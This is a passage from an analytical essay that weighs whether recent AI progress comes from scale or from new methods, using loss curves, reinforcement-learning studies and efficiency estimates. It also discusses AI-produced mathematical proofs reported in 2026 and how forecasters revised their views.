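| Longer reasoning | More computation per answer, with the parameters unchanged | No | Disputed | No |
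| Tools | Access to programs such as a search engine or code interpreter | No | No | No |

How to classify the disputed entries depends on where a reasoning model's abilities come from. Raschka thinks pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. If that is right, believers can credit scale with much of what reasoning models do, but they can't if reinforcement learning creates abilities that pretraining did not. Some believers avoid the problem by counting anything that turns compute into ability as scaling, but then nearly every row qualifies and almost no result could count against them.

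### The wall claims of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were improving models less than AI companies had hoped. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told Reuters that the age of scaling was over and that everyone was looking for the next thing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that there was no wall. People repeated the claim in 2025, when GPT-4.5, a much larger model, and then GPT-5 disappointed many users. That November Sutskever told Patel that the age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research was starting.

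The losses OpenAI published a year later support part of this. Mowshowitz points out that they barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

OpenAI's nearly flat loss curve could mean that scaling stopped working or that OpenAI stopped scaling. gw takes the second view in *gw's Shortform* (2026), calling it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work, reports that Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's barely changed. This favors gw's explanation, because a general limit on pretraining should have flattened both companies' losses.

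AI abilities kept improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The best fit was a separate trend for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Those three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Anyone who predicted in 2024 that AI progress would stop was wrong, but someone who predicted only that the next gains would need a new method has a good case.

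### How much came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lower loss therefore can't explain the 22-point difference. If those scores are on Epoch AI's index, where the frontier rises by 16.6 points a year, the difference is worth about 16 months of progress.

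That leaves reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it makes possible. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate their effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He compared a model without reasoning training, a later version with that training but no time to reason, and the later version reasoning at length. Most of the gain came from letting the later version reason at length.

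This matters for cost because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question. But Ord's split also depends on the order of the steps. A model without the training might gain little from reasoning at length, in which case much of the gain from both steps would be due to the training. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the conclusion that progress depends on costs nobody can keep paying. One reader suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the models' time horizon does.

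In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord also estimated that compute for reinforcement learning might have to grow about a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Developers could make the early increases cheaply because they had started with so little of this compute. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning catching up with the scale of pretraining. If the acceleration then stopped, it would have brought the longer trend forward by less than a year in total.

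The timing at different companies fits this account. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist writes that people usually explain the later speed-up by saying coding agents now help with AI development, and asks why it can't be the same boost from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. The question is fair because each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up.

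In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open models did not come through lower loss. Ivanov took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of each one's base model, and fitted the reasoning models' scores on Epoch AI's index to that loss and the release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent, did not come through lower loss. The other half isn't all due to scale either, because better data and algorithms also lower loss.

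### Patel's missing learner

In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), Patel argued that the way companies use reinforcement learning shows that their models lack the human ability to learn on the job. The companies were paying for large numbers of practice environments to teach skills such as browsing the web or building a spreadsheet, whereas people don't rehearse every program they might use before starting a job. Patel reasoned that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that general AI isn't close if they won't.

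Companies could reply that teaching a common skill once and copying it to every user is cheaper than having each copy learn it. Patel expected this reply and answered that most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace, which nobody can build in beforehand. That answer is good, but he still infers too much from what companies buy, because even a capable general learner would benefit from practice, as trainee pilots do from simulators. A more direct test would be whether models trained on many skills get faster at learning others. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that they do, although its developers could have trained it on similar games, and none of the ARC-AGI-3 games lasts as long as a job.

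### Better algorithms and better data

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts an improvement in algorithms, data or training technique as algorithmic progress if it lets a model reach the same capability with less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in two years.

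Sara Hooker, who formerly led research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that small recent models beat much larger old ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which is only a year older and has over 20 times as many parameters.

Parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute. Meta trained the small Llama model on 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the 6ND rule Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. Hooker's point still holds after this correction. If the developers had used the same method and the same kind of text, the Chinchilla formula would give Llama a loss of 2.02 and Falcon a lower loss of 1.93. Llama's better performance must therefore come from differences in method or text. But size still helps, since Meta also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in much the same way, and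 it beat the small one.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the contributions of data and model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and better recipes the same effect as 3.7 times more.

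Multiplied together, the two gains amount to about a 44-fold improvement in efficiency over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Sixfold a year for six years would be about 47,000-fold. Several things could explain the difference. Patel and Han were limited to public methods, their largest run was ten million times smaller than 10^26 operations, and they studied only pretraining. Estimates based on the benchmark scores of released models can also include gains from reasoning training and from practice aimed at the benchmarks themselves. "Algorithmic efficiency" therefore covers more than one quantity, and a rate of improvement means little unless the task and the amount of compute are given.

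Patel and Han warn that their ranking may not hold for large models. A small network has little capacity, so its developers must choose its training text carefully, while a large one can take in a lot of mediocre text. They also think better model designs mattered mainly because they made large runs possible, since older designs become unstable or run out of memory as they grow. An experiment at a fixed, small budget does not measure that benefit.

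Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also says that Anthropic used under 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It is less than twice the compute of the largest run of 2024, which was about 5 × 10^25 operations. By the Chinchilla formula, doubling compute removes only about 12 percent of the loss above the floor, so most of these models can't owe their advantage over the leading models of 2024 to bigger training runs. But a commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" allows for exceptions, which may include Anthropic's strongest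 models. Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future ones would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). If Sonnet 3.7 was far below 10^26 operations, later models could be much bigger and still fall below that level.

### Finding algorithms takes compute

Believers can reply that companies find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. If a company tries 1,000 ideas, each with one percent of the compute of its final training run, the search uses ten times as much compute as the run. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast raises the overall pace of progress by only 15 to 20 percent, partly because algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments as well as labor.

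Accounting methods can also hide this work. As chips get faster and companies connect more of them, engineers have to find new ways to keep the chips busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* observes that if engineers only maintain the share of each chip's capacity in use, an outsider sees more compute but no algorithmic progress, even though the larger run would have been impossible without their work.

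The reply shows that compute matters, but it changes the hypothesis. In 2020 believers said that a larger network would gain abilities because it was larger. The reply is instead that a company with more compute finds better methods sooner, which many skeptics would accept. Sutton and LeCun, for example, want new methods and expect to need experiments to find them. The reply also needs evidence that more compute speeds up discovery. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether past algorithmic progress would have been slower without the datacenter boom. That can't be observed directly, but a company could give similar teams different compute budgets for experiments and compare the efficiency gains they find.

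### Why loss fell faster in 2026

If compute grows by the same factor every year, a scaling law implies that loss will fall by less each year. But when Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, they found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend.

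Under a power law, more compute could make loss fall 7.1 times as fast only if the logarithm of compute grew at least 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been doubling each year, it would have had to start growing by a factor of about 140 (2^7.1) each year.

gw thinks a backlog explains much of the drop. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all that research at once, and then used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. This would make the steep part of the curve a period of catching up. Anthropic had less to catch up on, and Techkoll reports that its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

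Some of the pattern may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for GPT-4o's switch to larger tokens. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so the switch could have hidden some earlier progress, though it wouldn't explain a drop two years later. OpenAI also tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and recent models train on more code than older ones. Ivanov got much the same results from code, web text and other material, so that worry is less serious, at least for open models.

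The weak hypothesis looks stronger than it did in 2025, but the record doesn't confirm it. OpenAI's loss fell well below GPT-4's 0.91, so the flat years did not mean it had reached a floor there. But OpenAI plotted loss against dates while changing its methods, and Raschka still wants a plot against training compute. If the points from one unchanged method followed a power law on that plot, they would support the weak hypothesis. A separate line for each new method would show how much the methods had added.

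The strong hypothesis faces a different difficulty, which is that ability has not closely tracked loss. Techkoll reports that loss fell much faster in 2026, but that two broad indexes of ability, Epoch AI's and METR's own, show no matching acceleration. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models had gained abilities with little change in loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering, and that OpenAI's models improved in loss and in token use at different times. That is plausible, but it means that loss alone predicts ability less well than the strong hypothesis suggests.

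### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the effect of scale from the effect of method, someone would have to train four models, using an old method and a new one, each with a small and a large amount of compute. All four would need the same tests, tools and time to reason. The scores in this table are invented.

| Method | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | 30 | 50 |
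| From 2026 | 45 | 80 |

Moving along a row changes only compute, and moving down a column changes only the method. The total gain is 50 points, but the split depends on which change comes first. If compute increases first, it accounts for 20 points and the method for 30. If the method changes first, it accounts for 15 and compute for 35. Each change adds 15 more points when it comes second because each makes the other more valuable, so neither side of the debate can fairly claim those 15 points alone.

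Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method whose benefit grows with scale. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might save about 10 percent of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but be equivalent to using four times the compute in a run of 10^25. Patel and Han ran a small version of the experiment and found little interaction between data and model design. But all of their runs were small, and they were not testing whether new methods work better with more compute.

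Each side should expect different results in the table. Supporters of the strong hypothesis should expect the 2023 method to gain new abilities at 10^26 operations, including on unfamiliar problems. Chollet and Marcus should expect that row to improve mainly at recall and familiar tasks. People who credit algorithms should expect the larger gains down the columns, where the method changes but the amount of compute does not. The tests would have to include problems that none of the developers had trained for, and the tester would have to report each ability separately, because a single average could hide whether the gains went beyond recall and familiar tasks.

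The top right cell would be hard to fill because no company has a commercial reason to spend 10^26 operations on a method it has abandoned. The old method might also fail at that size for the engineering reasons Patel and Han describe. A cheaper experiment would stop at 10^24 operations and start several steps lower, which would show the trend for each method but not what happens at the frontier. Companies could also publish the compute, loss and test scores of the smaller models they already train when planning a large one. They usually train those with a single method, so the results would fill in most of a row at no extra training cost.

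## New mathematics and real work as evidence

Companies publish too little for outsiders to say how much of their models' progress came from scale. Outsiders can more easily judge what the models can do, and much of the best evidence since May 2026 comes from previously unsolved mathematical problems.

### Why an open problem is a strong test

A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Even the hardest exams don't offer this guarantee, because whoever wrote the questions knows the answers. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark comes close by using mostly unpublished problems. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem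 that had defeated every earlier AI. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

A computer can also check a proof, so the two sides don't have to agree on a judge. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but these statements can be short. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives an important example that takes nine lines. Aaronson noted in November, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that mathematicians had retracted several AI results without a Lean certificate but none with one.

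Companies choose which proofs to announce, which could exaggerate how often models succeed. For its largest release, on October 6, OpenAI disclosed how many problems its model had attempted. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, published results on 372, and counted 63 percent of those results as full solutions. The model therefore fully solved about 6 percent of the problems by OpenAI's count. Someone who thought models could only retrieve known answers should have expected no full solutions.

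### What the models proved

| Announced in 2026 | Problem | Result | Who did what |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | Erdős's unit-distance conjecture (1946) | False | An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, and people improved on it within weeks |
| October 5 | 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses | Both false | An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and two computer scientists simplified and strengthened it |
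| October 6 | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | True | An OpenAI model wrote the proof |
| October 26 | Local smoothing conjecture (1991) | True in every dimension | OpenAI's models wrote the proof, and a Lean version followed a day later |
| October 26 | Exponential Time Hypothesis (1999) | False | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each found a refutation |
| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis (1859) | True | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked out the approach with Claude, which supplied many of the later ideas |

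The local smoothing conjecture is about how sharply waves can focus. A wave can become extremely concentrated, but only briefly, so it is usually much less concentrated than at its peak. The proof also settles two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Previously, people had proved local smoothing only in two dimensions, in 2019, and the Kakeya conjecture only up to three, in 2025.

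The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. If the hypothesis were true, every algorithm for n variables would need time 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as about

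2^(K × n × log log n/√(log n))

where K is a constant. The fraction log log n/√(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. It shrinks very slowly, though. With K = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is 0.97n for a million variables and still 0.46n for 10^100. The refutation undermines the many results that assumed the hypothesis, but it won't make everyday software faster.

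The same is true of 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams lower the exponent of the running time from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, this would save about 1 percent of the work, even with no extra overhead. The exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network falls from 3 to 2.9995.

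The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a standard estimate. The quasi-Riemann result holds the error to roughly x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis to roughly x^(1/2). For the approximately 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, ignoring logarithmic factors, the weaker result allows an error of about 5 percent, while the full hypothesis allows about one part in 18 billion. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

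### How far people guided the models

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The site that hosts the paper labels it as primarily AI-generated text and says that people understand "some parts" of it.

OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October 6 proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much the others depended on well-chosen instructions. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out a brute-force search by thousands of agents for most of them. The quasi-Riemann proof was an exception to OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took far more computation.

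The best account of a collaboration is Alpöge's own, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof derives from Stepanov's proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which functions replace whole numbers. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, meaning that a function can equal zero several times over at the same point. Finding an equivalent for whole numbers is hard because it is something like differentiating them. Alpöge and Claude had two useful ideas in a toy problem, and Alpöge found a setting where the same ideas might work for the real one. This led them to chain together theta lifts, an existing way of carrying functions from one kind of symmetry to another, with each link imitating one degree of multiplicity. When they were summing over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge says Claude made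 tens of contributions on this level and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The Riemann proof doesn't show that Claude could have chosen the approach alone, and an amateur with the same model might have made no progress. But Alpöge could not have guided Claude to a memorized proof, because no earlier proof existed.

### Known techniques or new ones

The skeptics' best reply, the idiom-library objection, is that a proof can be new even if every technique in it is old. Several of the 2026 results support this objection. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a ChatGPT proof of another Erdős conjecture. In the article, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that people had always started with the same standard steps, while the model used a formula well known in related fields that nobody had thought to try.

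The unit-distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the counterexample to it innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, argues that an AI disproof, apparently the same one, used only existing techniques and that "the novelty is entirely in the synthesis". Both descriptions can be true. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman suggests that AI systems achieve such successes because they can try all the known methods and keep going for longer than people "without getting overwhelmed".

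The quasi-Riemann proof is the most impressive example of recombination. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof uses previously hidden connections between old concepts. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new ones. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

This reply leaves the skeptics with a much weaker claim than they started with. In March 2026 Chollet said that models had very little ability to recombine what they know when faced with a new problem. A model that proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by recombining known ideas has a great deal of that ability, at least in mathematics. Williams recalls Tao saying that same month that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving it should take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection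 between two separate areas. By that standard, connecting old ideas can be as great an achievement as inventing a new one.

Models may also have produced new techniques. The key to the local smoothing proof is a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The quasi-Riemann paper contains a new sieve (a method for counting primes by filtering out other numbers), though its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. Four other papers in the same release cite it. The most telling example is the "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on October 6, which is the first entry in Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof. If number theorists confirm that the determinant was new and that the proof depends on it, one company's model invented a technique that helped solve a different,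 much harder problem within six weeks. That would meet a strict test of the idiom-library objection.

It may take years to find out why a theorem proved by AI is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) goes further, arguing that a proof has to give people understanding and that AI proofs have not done so. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't count against the model's ability, since a proof can be correct long before anyone has explained it well. Explanations can also come quickly. Two researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports another a month later.

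The claim that models can't invent a technique is therefore still defensible, but barely, and mostly because people disagree about what counts as inventing one. A blind comparison could settle the question. Some specialists would rewrite recent breakthroughs by people and by AI in the same style, and others, who didn't know the source, would judge which contained a new technique. If they found new techniques in the AI proofs as often as in the human ones, a skeptic could maintain the claim only by denying that most human breakthroughs are inventive too.

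A stronger objection is that success in mathematics may not carry over to work where nobody can score an answer quickly, because mathematics gives developers an unusually clear signal for reinforcement learning. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Refuting this objection would require evidence that models do well at work only experienced people can judge, preferably without having been trained on that kind of work.

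### Discoveries that may not have been new

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers, and Weil deleted the post. The literature search was useful, but it provided almost no evidence of reasoning.

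The mistake was possible because few people were working on those problems. It would be much harder to make with a famous problem. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, are among the experts studying its refutation, and they would almost certainly have known of an earlier one.

Unpublished work is harder to rule out as the source of a model's result. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.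 He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

Anthropic says two groups found the same system independently, as often happens in science. If so, the result is still evidence of what the agents can do, but it is much weaker evidence if information passed from one group to the other. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the full record of the agents' instructions and searches. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, so this result has no equivalent of a Lean check either.

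### Research and office work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. In October 2026 they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

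These figures suggest that METR's time horizons overstate how well models do real work. Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon was about 12 hours in February, but eight months later OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the models differ and OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over. But a large gap would make sense if models do better on tasks like METR's, where success is easy to check.

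Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) instead supports the believers. It tests research taste, the judgment of which experiment to run next, which is one of the skills skeptics have the most reason to think models lack. On each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for a fixed coding agent to run and drew conclusions from the results. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the attempts by 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that they caught up with the best human attempts only around the summer of 2026. Eight tasks is a small sample, and all of them produced measurable results. Models still did badly when METR asked them to design new evaluations, where people had to judge whether the results were useful.

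Business surveys show far less change than the tests do. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16 percent of employees use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent.

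Such figures depend on adoption as well as ability. Suppose AI saves 40 percent of the time on any task people use it for, a quarter of businesses use it, and those businesses use it for a tenth of their work. The economy then saves 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of its working time. A model that saved twice as much time would raise this to 2 percent, but so would using the existing model for twice as much work. Flat profits could therefore mean either that the model is weak or that companies haven't learned to use a capable one. They are still fair evidence against the prediction that better models would quickly transform business, since that prediction assumes rapid adoption too.

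A better test of ability would be to buy finished work. Researchers could post real jobs, such as a tax return or a set of building plans, accept bids from people and AI systems, and have customers judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI produced them. This test would not have to wait for companies to reorganize, which may take years, and it would include messy jobs that benchmark designers avoid.

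### How people changed their minds

Almost nobody expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2026. In July, Metaculus forecasters projected a proof in the 2040s, and shortly before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem (a group that includes the Riemann hypothesis) by the end of the year. One reader of Aaronson's blog had bet a penny that someone would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027.

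The proof is unusually good evidence about the pace of progress because people had said for decades that solving this problem would be a sign of very advanced AI. Like the earlier surprises on benchmarks, it counts against predictions of slow progress, but it doesn't show that scale was the cause.

Mowshowitz quotes an observation that the probability on a prediction market of someone resolving, before 2028, P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent in about a week. He thinks 5 percent was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

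Patel changed his mind a week before the Riemann announcement. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. That progress supports the first prediction better than the second, because an experiment can show within days whether a new training method works. Results in law, management and medicine can rarely be checked so quickly, and Patel's earlier argument that most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace still applies to those fields.

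Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan draw this distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect rapid progress to continue and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also expect people and institutions to determine how quickly AI has its effects. OpenAI's task figures fit this view well, while *TasteVal* suggests that part of the gap may close quickly once someone finds a way to measure the work.

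AI researcher Ege Erdil kept to a longer forecast even after the Riemann proof. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel and Erdil should therefore expect quite different things by the end of 2030, which makes their disagreement a good one to bet on.

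The best-known skeptics of language models have more to explain than they did in January. Chollet's remark about recombination predates both the mathematical results and Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3, and it fits neither. Marcus and two colleagues argued earlier in 2026 that people were mistaking benchmark scores for real-world flexibility. That argument doesn't explain away the proofs, because open problems aren't benchmarks, but the proofs don't demonstrate flexibility outside mathematics. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, names Marcus among those the result surprised. Marcus could still point out that Lean is the kind of symbolic system he has long wanted to see combined with neural networks, though how much the models relied on it while searching for ideas is mostly unpublished.

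This evidence has weakened LeCun's position the least. He left Meta to start a company that builds models of the physical world, and results in number theory hardly test his claim that text is a poor source for such models. A robot that learned mainly from text and could work in an unfamiliar kitchen would be much stronger evidence against his claim than a solution to another Millennium Prize problem.
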